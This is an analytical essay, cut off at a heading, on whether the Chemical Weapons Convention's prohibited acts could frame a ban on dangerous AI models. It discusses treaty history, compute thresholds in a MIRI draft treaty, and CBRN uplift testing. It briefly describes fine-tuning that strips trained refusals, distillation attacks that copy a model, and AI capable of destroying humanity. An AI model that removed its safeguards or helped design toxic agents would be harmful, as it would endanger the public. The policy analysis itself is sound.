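# The Chemical Weapons Convention's prohibited acts applied to AI models

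## What the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids and what an AI model is

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a disarmament treaty that states began to sign in Paris in January 1993 and that took effect in April 1997. Its first article prohibits states from developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, among other things. A prohibition on dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) models would need its own list of prohibited acts, and the Convention's list is an obvious one to try because diplomats spent some thirty years working out which acts it had to cover. Those acts may not fit AI models, however, because the drafters had in mind physical substances measured by weight, and an AI model is a file.

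### The acts in Article I

The treaty text in PacLII's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a legal database's copy, has each state party undertake "never under any circumstances" to do any of the following:

- Article I(1)(a): "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain" chemical weapons, or "transfer" them, directly or indirectly, to anyone;
- Article I(1)(b): "use" them;
- Article I(1)(c): engage in military "preparations" to use them;
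- Article I(1)(d): "assist, encourage or induce" anyone, in any way, to do what the Convention forbids to a state party.

Article I(2) adds a duty to "destroy" the chemical weapons that a state owns or possesses, or that are located in any place under its jurisdiction or control. Bothe's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2011) sorts these duties by branch of law. It classes the verbs in Article I(1)(a) as arms control, the duty to destroy as disarmament, and the ban on use as part of the law of armed conflict. These categories are useful here because an AI prohibition might include duties from one branch without the others.

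The opening phrase rules out retaliation with chemical weapons, even against a state that never joined the treaty, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the US government's commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The ban on use also covers civil wars, domestic conflicts and state-sponsored terrorism.

These undertakings bind states. They extend to private people through Article VII, which requires each state to prohibit anyone on its territory from doing what the state itself may not do, to back the prohibition with criminal law, and to apply that law to its own nationals abroad. India's statute, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), accordingly covers Indian citizens outside India and the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies. The ban on use has a wider reach than the rest. *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*,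 a fact sheet by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats it as customary law, which also binds non-member states and armed groups. Article VII would matter more for AI than it does for nerve gas, since private companies train most of the strongest models.

Article I(2) applies "jurisdiction or control" to places, and the simpler ideas of owning and possessing to objects. According to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the negotiators chose this wording because they could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent when a company it partly owns develops the agent in another country, and international law was clearer about places. Unlike a drum of mustard agent, a file can be stored in data centres in four countries at once, and the same wording would then give four governments a duty over what is, for practical purposes, one thing.

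### What counts as a chemical weapon

Article II defines a chemical weapon in three parts, which count "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them); munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm by releasing them; and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. An empty shell can therefore be a chemical weapon, and so can a tank of liquid with no shell nearby. *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a 2000 fact sheet from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, explains that the definition covers the parts separately because armies may store them apart. In a binary munition, the two chemicals meet only shortly before firing or on the way to the target. Artillery and aircraft that could deliver gas but were not designed solely for that purpose fall outside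 the definition.

The first part of the definition contains the rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit the purpose. Article II recognises four groups of permitted purposes:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
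- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, for instance fuels and lubricants;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Convention permits four groups of purposes and forbids all others, without listing the forbidden ones. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, makes this point in discussing chlorine. Because every other purpose is forbidden, the definition of a chemical weapon also covers chemicals that nobody has yet made.

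The test considers both the holder's intention and the type and quantity of the chemical. Intention matters because the same chemical can be a weapon for one holder and not for another. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were all weapons in the First World War, and all three are ingredients of ordinary commercial products. Type and quantity limit what a holder can plausibly claim to intend. The American commentary gives the example of using nerve gas to capture escaped prisoners. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for it. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify holding a little sarin, and the Convention lets each state run a single small-scale facility for such needs, but the same explanation would not be plausible for a warehouse full of sarin.

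The Convention lets defenders hold some toxic chemicals to study them for protective purposes. A similar exception for AI would let a government, or a laboratory it trusts, hold a dangerous model to find out what attackers could do with it. Limits on quantity keep the chemical exception small, but no limit that simple exists for AI models.

Article VI(1) gives every party the right to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, retain, transfer and use" toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. This list includes all six verbs in Article I(1)(a) except "stockpile". The definition of a chemical weapon therefore separates lawful from unlawful chemistry, based on purpose, type and quantity. The verbs ensure that once something counts as a weapon, a state has no lawful way to obtain or keep it. Applying the verbs to AI models without a comparable definition would leave out the harder part.

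The Convention also has three schedules, or lists, of chemicals. People often take them for the list of what the treaty forbids, but OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they do not define chemical weapons. They sort chemicals for inspection:

| Schedule | Main criteria for listing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past use as a weapon, or close kinship to one; little or no permitted use | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard, ricin |
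| 2 | Significant risk; no large-scale commercial production | Amiton; precursors of Schedule 1 agents |
| 3 | Past use as a weapon, or importance in making one; large-scale commercial production possible | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

A chart in OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2018) places sulfur mustard in Schedule 1 and chemicals used to make it in Schedules 2 and 3. Inspectors watch Schedule 1 most closely. A toxic chemical on no schedule is still a weapon if someone intends to use it as one. An AI prohibition could likewise pair a broad definition for the courts with a short list of models or facilities for inspectors, and the list could then change without changing what the law forbids.

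### Why the drafters forbade a chain of acts

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, the Convention's forerunner, banned the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes it as a contract between its parties. If one side used gas, the other could respond with gas, and the ban did not extend to states outside the Protocol, colonies or insurgent groups. Many governments made this explicit in reservations. The Protocol did not ban development, production or stockpiling, so a party could legally build an arsenal.

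Before settling on a promise not to use gas, the delegates considered banning the export of gases intended for war, according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015). Theodore Burton, an American senator, proposed the ban at the arms trade conference that produced the Protocol. The conference's technical committee consulted scientists, who reported that peacetime industry used all the materials of chemical warfare every day. A chemist from Columbia University added that factories could switch to war production almost overnight. The committee concluded that a trade ban would be impractical in most cases and useless against any power with its own chemical industry. Its rapporteur, an Italian general, added that a ban would leave countries without a chemical industry dangerously exposed. A British delegate observed that stopping exports would not stop use.

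In 1920 the French delegate René Viviani told a League of Nations committee that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder for gas than for guns. He meant this as a reason for pessimism. By the late 1920s, according to The Trench (2015), a slide presentation on the century since the first large gas attack at Ypres, diplomats had also concluded that preventing chemical war required a ban on peacetime preparations. A League report of May 1932 then laid the foundations of the general purpose criterion. By distinguishing chlorine for industry from chlorine for shells, the criterion allowed the law to forbid production and trade for weapons without closing the chemical industry.

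A broader ban took another sixty years, and in that time the limits of banning only use became clear. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, estimates that some 25 states were developing chemical weapons capabilities by the 1970s and 1980s, and Iraq used such weapons against Iran. The negotiating committee's chairman presented the final draft in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He called the acts in Article I an "exhaustive list" that delegations had "fought for long and hard", and described the prohibitions together as a total ban on chemical weapons and on any activity aimed at their use or contributing to it.

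The Convention's prohibitions can be read as closing ways around one another. A state barred only from producing chemical weapons could buy them, so the list includes acquiring them by other means. A state barred from acquiring new weapons could keep its old ones, so the list includes retaining them. A state with no weapons of its own could help an ally, so the list includes assisting others. According to the American account, the drafters added a ban on military preparations to make it harder to run a secret programme or achieve "breakout", a rapid move from apparent compliance to a usable arsenal.

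Much of the 1925 objection to banning trade in chemical weapons also applies to AI. The same factory can make both dangerous and useful products, and a trade ban does little against a country that can make its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention addressed this problem by using purpose, type and quantity to decide what is forbidden. How far those criteria can work for AI depends on what sort of thing a model is.

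### How developers make, store, copy and run a model

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that specifies how to calculate with them. The weights determine what the model can do. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and no engineer chose any of them by hand.

A training run sets a model's weights. For a language model, developers begin with random weights and have the program predict the next fragment of a text. They measure the error and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, then repeat this with more text an enormous number of times. They count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A large run keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Developers usually follow it with shorter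 rounds of training on worked examples and graded answers, which turn the text predictor into an assistant and train it to refuse certain requests.

The end result is a file. If a model has one trillion weights and its developer stores each in one byte, the file takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can send it in under fifteen minutes. The copy is identical to the original and does not degrade.

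Anyone who has the file can also change it by fine-tuning, a further and usually much cheaper training run that starts from the existing weights. Fine-tuning can make a model better at, say, organic chemistry. It can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in, so a model's safe behaviour at release does not guarantee that modified versions will behave safely.

Using the model is a separate step called inference, in which chips load the weights into memory and calculate with them to produce each fragment of output. If each chip in the example has 100 gigabytes of memory, at least ten must work together to run the model. Each copy of the model working on a task is called a running instance, and with enough chips a single weights file can support thousands of them. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the file private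 and sell access to the model, which makes it closed-weight. Their customers send in questions and get answers without receiving the weights.

Several of these facts have no counterpart in a chemical arsenal. The most obvious is that almost all the cost of a model is in training it, after which the developer can make as many copies as it wants to store. A state that has made ten tonnes of nerve agent must repeat the work to make an eleventh, using more precursors and running more risk of discovery.

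Transferring an AI model also differs from transferring chemical weapons, because the sender still has the weights file. When one army ships shells to another, its own stock shrinks, and an auditor who knows the starting figure can find the gap. Sending or stealing a weights file leaves no such gap, and a developer may learn of a theft only from network logs or when the model turns up somewhere else.

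A "dangerous capability" is an ability that a prohibition would target, such as substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks. It normally sits in the same weights as everything else the model can do, so the file that explains reaction rates to a student may also help somebody else make a poison. Chlorine also has both peaceful and military uses, but a chlorine plant can separate the batch for a waterworks from a batch for shells, and the two consignments differ in size, packaging and destination. It may not be possible to separate a model's dangerous capabilities from its other abilities in this way.

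A weights file on a disk cannot leak or poison anybody the way a corroding drum of chemical agent can. It can do harm only with chips and electricity, and the scale of the harm depends partly on the number of chips. But the Convention treats a precursor in one building and an empty munition in another as chemical weapons "together or separately", so by the same reasoning weights without chips could still be forbidden. General-purpose chips look more like an artillery piece, which can fire a chemical shell but which the Convention does not prohibit.

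### Two questions that people often confuse

If the Convention as it stands applies to an AI model that helps someone make a chemical weapon, it does so through what people do with the model, most plausibly through the verb "assist". The object of the prohibition is still a chemical, and a model's weights are neither a toxic chemical nor a munition. The third part of the definition of a chemical weapon is also a poor fit, because the American commentary reads "directly" there as "solely", and a general-purpose model has many other uses.

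Whether the Convention already applies to AI models is a separate question from whether a new law could copy the Convention's list of prohibited acts and replace chemical weapons with dangerous models. If offering a model to a nerve-agent programme counts as assistance today, it does not follow that holding the same model is unlawful, just as the ban on helping such a programme does not make it unlawful to own a chemistry library. And if the Convention turned out not to cover AI at all, its list of acts might still be a good template for a new law, which could also cover models whose danger has nothing to do with chemistry, such as those that carry out cyberattacks.

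### Three tests for a borrowed verb

Article I remains grammatical if "the weights of a dangerous model" replaces "chemical weapons" throughout, but that doesn't show whether each verb still has any effect. Three questions provide a better test for every verb on the list.

The Convention forbids developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons, which are separate acts. Chemists develop an agent in a laboratory, workers produce it in a plant, and soldiers stockpile it in a depot, so an inspector could visit each site in turn. For an AI model, a single command that copies a file may complete some of these stages at once, so two or three of the verbs would describe one event. This overlap need not be a defect, since the drafters wanted no gaps, but a verb that adds nothing to the others gives a false impression of coverage.

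Under the Convention, quantity helps determine whether a substance is a weapon, and numerical thresholds determine which facilities are subject to the inspection rules. One copy of a model's weights file can be enough for any purpose, good or bad, so similar quantity rules for AI would have to measure something other than the number of files.

*Could an outsider detect a breach?* Routine inspection under the Convention is largely accounting. Bothe describes inspectors comparing what went into a plant with what came out, with the schedules directing most of their attention to the riskiest substances. Any party that suspects an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection, although none had done so when he wrote in 2011. This accounting works because chemicals don't multiply by themselves. Training a model can take thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which an outsider may be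 able to detect, but copying a model file to a second disk leaves very little evidence.

A treaty may still have reason to prohibit an act that cannot be reliably detected. The Geneva Protocol had no verification provisions, as Arms Control Law notes, but it sustained a norm against using chemical weapons for decades, even though states repeatedly broke it. The Convention's negotiators wanted verification as well. By Bothe's account, the talks lasted more than twenty years, and the chief obstacle was designing a compliance system that would be effective without being too intrusive.

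## Develop

"Develop" is the first verb in Article I(1)(a), and the Convention does not define it, although the chairman who presented the final draft in 1992 wrote in his note for the Conference on Disarmament that Article II defined all the important terms in Article I. His claim holds for the nouns. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) carefully defines chemical weapons, precursors and riot control agents, and it defines "production" for the purposes of the article on industry. Readers have to work out from the rest of the treaty when a chemist's research becomes the development of a weapon, and a law that borrowed the verb for AI would have the same problem.

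### Where research ends

Article I does not mention research, and Article II lists research among the permitted purposes. The omission looks deliberate. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, Article X gives states a right to work on defences against chemical weapons and lists research and development separately. The drafters evidently treated them as distinct acts, and of the two, Article I names only development.

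Article III gives some idea of what "develop" means in the Convention. Each state must declare any site that it or anyone on its territory has designed, built or used since 1946 "primarily for development of chemical weapons", including laboratories and test and evaluation sites. This describes a programme with its own premises, where people test candidate agents and work towards something an army could use. But the duty to declare is narrower than the prohibition. A state that developed a nerve agent in part of a university chemistry department would break Article I even though the building was not used "primarily" for that.

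In unclear cases, the general purpose criterion decides whether work counts as development. Making a small amount of a new nerve agent is research if the chemist is looking for an antidote, but weapons development if the chemist is choosing a filling for shells. Elsewhere in the Convention, quantity helps expose false claims about purpose, but it is less useful here because laboratory work needs little of an agent whatever the aim. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as who funds the work and whether anyone is also studying how the agent survives storage or an explosion.

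Munitions are easier to judge than chemicals because Article II defines them by their design and makes no exception for permitted purposes, so nobody has to establish what the engineers intended. This difference will matter for AI, since some models resemble a multipurpose chemical and a few resemble a munition.

### Toxic molecules on a computer

One well-known exercise falls close to the line between research and development. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how the organisers of an international conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in 2020 to speak about how AI drug-design software might be misused. The company, based in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs for rare and communicable diseases. Sean Ekins and his colleagues used their own model to propose toxic molecules,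 and it generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours. They made none of them, and in 2022 they published an account of the exercise as a warning.

The treaty does not settle whether designing a chemical agent on a computer counts as developing a weapon, but the better reading is that it can if the designer means somebody to make and use the agent. Article II defines a toxic chemical by its action on living things, and a structure in a computer file has no such action, so a list of molecules may not itself be a chemical weapon. But "develop" would lose most of its meaning if it required a finished substance, because "produce" already covers making one, and design is an ordinary part of developing anything.

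On that reading, the company did not breach the convention, because its staff wanted to show chemical weapons experts what might go wrong, which is research and arguably also a protective purpose. A military laboratory that ran the same software for the same six hours to choose an agent for its shells would be in breach before it handled any chemicals, even if its results were identical to the company's.

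Anyone judging such a case has to infer the designer's intent from outward signs, which may become harder to find. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It added that automated laboratories, which depend less on skilled staff and let customers work remotely, might change the traditional indicators of weapons work. The group recommended that the OPCW draw up new indicators and share them with member states. It also observed that misuse can result from ignorance or from trusting a machine's output too much. A prohibition that depends on intent would not cover people who do harm that way.

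The forbidden object here is the chemical. The drug-discovery model was a lawful tool before and after the exercise. If the model were the forbidden object, the question would be when its makers developed it.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and tools

Developers build a large model in stages. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run, gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training covers everything that comes later, including fine-tuning. Developers may then connect the finished model to tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or the controls of an automated laboratory.

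A model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, but this stage of training reveals the least about its developer's intent, because useful and dangerous abilities come from the same text. If intent determines whether a company has developed a dangerous model, then a company that pre-trains a general model for office work, programming and homework has not done so, whatever abilities the model turns out to have.

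Fine-tuning can show a developer's purpose more clearly than pre-training does. A general model trained further on weapons data resembles the munitions in Article II, because its design shows its purpose. Removing a model's refusals is harder to classify. It may add no new knowledge, since the dangerous knowledge was already in the weights and the refusals only kept it from users. A law would therefore have to choose between two meanings of "dangerous capability". If the phrase refers to what a model will do as released, the offender is the person who removed the refusals, perhaps on a small budget. If it refers to anything that cheap fine-tuning can bring out, the forbidden development took place in pre-training, and the offender is a developer who may have meant no harm.

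Tools change what a system can do without changing the weights, so a ban on developing dangerous weights would miss them. For example, a model that can only describe an attack on a computer network can attempt one when somebody gives it a way to run code and a network connection. The Convention handles a comparable problem in binary munitions by treating each ingredient as a weapon even while the two are apart. It can do so because the ingredients are toxic chemicals or precursors, which its definition already covers. No sensible definition of a dangerous model would include a search engine in the same way.

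The verb "develop" carries over to AI models quite well because it covers every stage from the first training run to the last. But pre-training, the stage outsiders have the best chance of noticing because it needs thousands of chips, is also the stage at which a developer's purpose is least visible. The purpose of malicious fine-tuning is plain to anyone who sees the data, but the work may take only a few chips, and few people would see it.

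### Capabilities that developers find by testing

Weapons chemists usually know what effect they want, but the developers of a general model often do not know what it can do until they test it, and the tests can be slow.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested a model for uplift before its release. Uplift is the real help a model gives non-experts in planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, beyond what public tools such as search engines offer. Participants had a little relevant education, which for the chemical scenarios meant at least one college-level course but no completed degree in the field. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another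 group worked only without the model, and a third had it from the start. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. This design let the team measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

The model's instructions were sometimes of expert quality across the different kinds of weapon, but the team could confirm a material uplift only for radiological ones. The model might therefore violate a ban on developing models with "expert-level" knowledge of weapons on several counts, but it would violate a ban that required proof of uplift on only one. Results also depend on how recent the models are. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier RAND Corporation trial, which found that access to a model made no significant difference to the viability of plans for biological attacks, but the models in that trial dated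 from the summer of 2023.

Either way, the developer learned the answer only after it had a model to test, so it had no measurement to use when it could still have decided not to develop the capability. A court applying an intent test would then have to decide whether intention includes side effects that a developer foresees but does not want. If intention covers only what developers aim at, almost no maker of a general model would ever breach the ban. Including foreseeable effects would probably put most makers of the largest models in breach, because a company that has watched a capability grow from one model to the next should expect it in the following one.

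Under Article II of the Convention, a plant that makes a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product of permitted work does not count as a chemical weapons production facility, provided that the by-product is no more than 3 per cent of total output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. The 3 per cent limit has no equivalent for a model, because nobody can state what share of its abilities is dangerous, and every copy contains all of them. Declaration and inspection would transfer more easily. A law could excuse a developer for a capability it did not intend if it had declared the training run in advance and let outside testers examine the result. What the developer did with the weights after a bad test result would then be a question of retaining them rather than developing them.

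### A draft treaty that presumes the aim

In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Development is also the first act the Convention prohibits, but the statement omits the Convention's opening phrase, "never under any circumstances", because the signatories asked for a ban that could end. The statement doesn't specify how to determine whether a project is developing superintelligence.

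Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI has argued for many years that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Article I of the draft commits each party not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence by any means, and to prevent others from doing so within its jurisdiction. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

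No government could safely test a model against that definition, and someone might build a model that meets it without meaning to. Scher and colleagues contrast their text with the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer certain lasers but does not try to stop anyone from testing one or making one by accident. They think a ban on superintelligence has to prevent such accidents. Their Article I therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

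To make this workable, the draft measures computation instead of asking about purpose. Its limits are as follows:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP). The ban begins at less computation than it took to train some well-known models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴. For a run in the monitored band, the developer must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve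 the run in writing. An international technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

Article II links these numbers to the prohibition. Any AI development that breaks the limits without the technical body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The clause provides no way to rebut this assumption.

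Like the MIRI draft, the Convention uses quantity as evidence of intent, but its general purpose criterion lets a chemical company hold thousands of tonnes of chlorine without asking permission, because the company's purpose justifies the amount. Under the MIRI draft, a large amount of computation is suspect for everyone, and a developer with a harmless purpose must obtain an exemption beforehand. The technical body may grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

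Intent still matters in some cases under the draft. A laboratory that sought superintelligence by a novel method with very little computation would still breach Article I, but other states would have to prove that superintelligence was its aim.

### A run of 9×10²³ FLOP

Suppose a company plans to pre-train a new model with 9×10²³ FLOP and then post-train it with another 2×10²³. The pre-training run is 90 times the size at which monitoring begins but just below the absolute limit, so the company may go ahead once the American and Chinese inspectors approve. The draft's plain text prohibits the planned post-training, however, because Article IV bans any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP, and the definition of post-training includes training that follows a model's own pre-training.

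The commentary accompanying the draft points to a different result, because Scher and colleagues explain there that they meant the 10²³ limit for models that already existed when the agreement took effect. If an inspector followed the commentary and exempted new models, the legality of the two runs would depend on whether they counted as one. Together they total 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the absolute limit, but each run alone is lawful with approval. Neither the definitions nor Article IV contains a rule for adding runs together, so a company could also try dividing its post-training into two runs of exactly 10²³ FLOP. Chemical inspectors have less of this problem because dividing a tonne of nerve agent among ten drums doesn't change the total amount.

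The draft counts either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the company pre-trained with 32-bit numbers, and if the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as in the draft's measure of chip capacity, the 9×10²³ operations would count as 1.8×10²⁴. The company would then have crossed the absolute limit before it began post-training.

Suppose that the company goes ahead with the oversized post-training run without permission, because it wants the model to read medical scans more accurately. The draft presumes that its aim is superintelligence, so the run counts as a breach of Article I rather than a technical excess. Other parties could respond with sanctions and, if those failed, with other means of disrupting the work. They would have to go through a dispute procedure, which Scher and colleagues include to avoid unnecessary action of this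 kind. Still, whether the company is exposed to these measures depends on a factor of two in a number that Scher and colleagues describe as a guess.

### Stopping a model before the first copy

The Convention can tolerate some failures at the development stage. A state that secretly designs a new agent must still build a plant, obtain precursors and fill munitions, and each step gives other states another chance to discover the programme. They have fewer chances to discover a dangerous model, because its developer can copy the weights as soon as training ends. This is the main argument for an AI prohibition to rely mostly on its ban on development, which takes effect before any copy exists.

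Scher and colleagues also argue that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They consider this more invasive because governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as who builds it. Their draft can leave people free to use existing models because it would apply before anyone had trained such a dangerous one.

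A ban on development may come too late. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and had released the weights of many of them, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using the released models. The limit on post-training is meant to prevent anyone from building something much stronger from these models, but it doesn't restrict what the models can already do. If one of them turns out to be dangerous, a development ban can't undo its release. The argument for a ban is therefore stronger the earlier governments adopt it, and it doesn't help them decide what to do if they adopt it late.

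Progress in training methods is the other weakness. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4×10²² in three years, and a little over a year later it would drop below 10²², where the draft requires no report. A single invention can also bring roughly two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, according to the same estimate.

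The draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research on better training methods, and it allows monitored training runs to use only techniques on an approved list. The Convention does not restrict research. A state with a better recipe for a nerve agent still needs precursors, a plant and munitions, but a better training method reduces the number of chips anybody needs, so each published improvement weakens the ban on development. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but justify these on the grounds that a limit on computation alone would not hold. If they are right, a ban on developing AI works only if it covers earlier stages of work than the ban on developing chemical weapons does. A government unwilling to police research would have to keep lowering its computation thresholds instead, and would eventually be monitoring ordinary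 computers.

### Computation as a stand-in for danger

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) object to compute thresholds altogether, arguing that they "falsely correlate" the amount of computation with what a model can do. They point out that other developers have matched existing large models with far less computation, and that models built for one military purpose can do better at it than general ones. The drug-discovery exercise supports their argument. Its specialised model for proposing molecules almost certainly took far less than 10²² FLOP to train, so under the MIRI draft a government weapons laboratory could build a similar one without telling anybody.

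Part of this criticism depends on the threshold that Khlaaf and colleagues were discussing. An American executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and they noted that almost no existing model reached the higher figure. The MIRI draft sets its ban at a hundredth of that figure, so fewer capable models would fall below it. The order's lower figure for biology suggests a partial answer for specialised models as well, which is to set a separate threshold for each kind of data that is dangerous in itself. Some models that take little compute to train also depend on a model that took much more. Khlaaf and colleagues describe attacks in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs until it behaves the same way, which is possible only if the other model already exists.

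Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They use computation instead, without claiming that it is a good measure, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it. This reasoning seems right, since a rule about development has to apply before the result exists and so must rely on something other than the result. It supports using computation rather than capability as the trigger, but it does not show that 10²⁴ is the right number or that one number could work for every kind of danger.

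The lower the threshold, the more harmless models it catches. A run of 2×10²⁴ FLOP might produce a translation system or a tutor, and the draft would ban the run unless the technical body exempted it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of beneficial AI as a drawback of their plan, but defend the plan by the size of the risk. If they are right that there is even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, losing some useful models matters much less than reducing that risk. People who put the chance far lower, or who want to prohibit models that help with weapons but don't want to prohibit superintelligence, have less reason to accept a threshold that treats every large model alike.

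For those people, the more useful part of the draft may be the monitored band, where computation only triggers scrutiny and the findings can stop a run. This is closer to how the Convention treats chemical plants, where inspectors concentrate on the risky ones and whether an activity is lawful still depends on its purpose. But it would require a quick test for dangerous capabilities, and the study by Gupta and colleagues needed a pool of recruits, two days of planning and panels of specialists to assess a single model. Repeating that on each intermediate version of a model would probably hold up the training run for much of its length.

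## Produce

A state that has developed a nerve agent has a recipe and perhaps a few grams of the substance. "Produce" covers the work of turning these into an arsenal, which takes a long time and is hard to hide. AI models have no such separate stage, because the developer has a complete, usable model as soon as training ends. Whether a ban on producing models would add anything to a ban on developing them depends on what "produce" could mean for a model.

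### Production in the Convention

Article II defines "production" as the formation of a chemical "through chemical reaction". It distinguishes this from processing, a physical step such as purifying or mixing that does not turn one chemical into another. In PacLII's text, both definitions apply only to Article VI, which covers lawful industry. "Produce" must have a broader meaning in Article I, because the Convention treats a line that fills shells as a weapons production facility even though filling involves no chemical reaction.

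The Convention defines a "chemical weapons production facility" as equipment, and the building that houses it, designed, built or used at any time since 1946 to fill chemical weapons or carry out the last stage of making an agent. At that stage, the material being processed includes either a Schedule 1 chemical or another chemical that could be used as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. A plant that makes only common ingredients falls outside the definition.

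A plant that could make less than one tonne of the agent a year is exempt from the Convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility. Capacity is the most the equipment can make in a year, based on test runs under conditions chosen for maximum output or, if there are none, on a calculation from the design. A plant that could make five tonnes a year is therefore not exempt, even if it has stood idle since it opened. The exemption covers only the plant, so a government that made ten kilograms of sarin for shells in a small laboratory would still have produced a chemical weapon.

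Article I(4) obliges each state to destroy its production facilities, but a state only has to declare its development laboratories. The difference makes sense because going from a sample to a stockpile takes so much work. A chemist can make a sample with glassware and a fume hood. Making tonnes takes large vessels that resist corrosion and shed heat safely, ventilation and waste treatment that keep the workers alive, bulk ingredients from suppliers who may question the order, and engineers with skills the chemist lacks. All this can take years. A state whose plant is destroyed has to start that work over, even if its chemists still know how to make the agent.

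### Making the weights

A training run is the closest counterpart to a chemical reaction, because it turns data and computation into new weights. But a ban on developing models already covers every training run, so a ban on producing them in this sense would add nothing.

A law could separate development from production by size. Developers usually train small models to test a design before they pay for a large run, so the small runs could count as development and the large run as production. This might help against a data-centre operator that trained a model to somebody else's design and claimed to have developed nothing, although a ban on assistance would also cover the operator. The larger problem is that a small test model may lack the dangerous abilities of the full-sized one, whereas a gram of sarin is the same poison as a tonne of it. Scaling up training gives the developer something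 different, so the large run also fits the description of development.

It is also hard to say when production in this sense would be complete. Mistral, a French AI company, opened a preview of its Mistral Large 4 model to customers on 6 October 2026 and kept training it. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), three more weeks of training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, from 28 to 41 per cent. Mistral could be said to have produced the model when the main run ended, when the preview opened or when the extra training finished. "Develop" covers the whole period, so there is no need to choose between these dates.

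### Making copies

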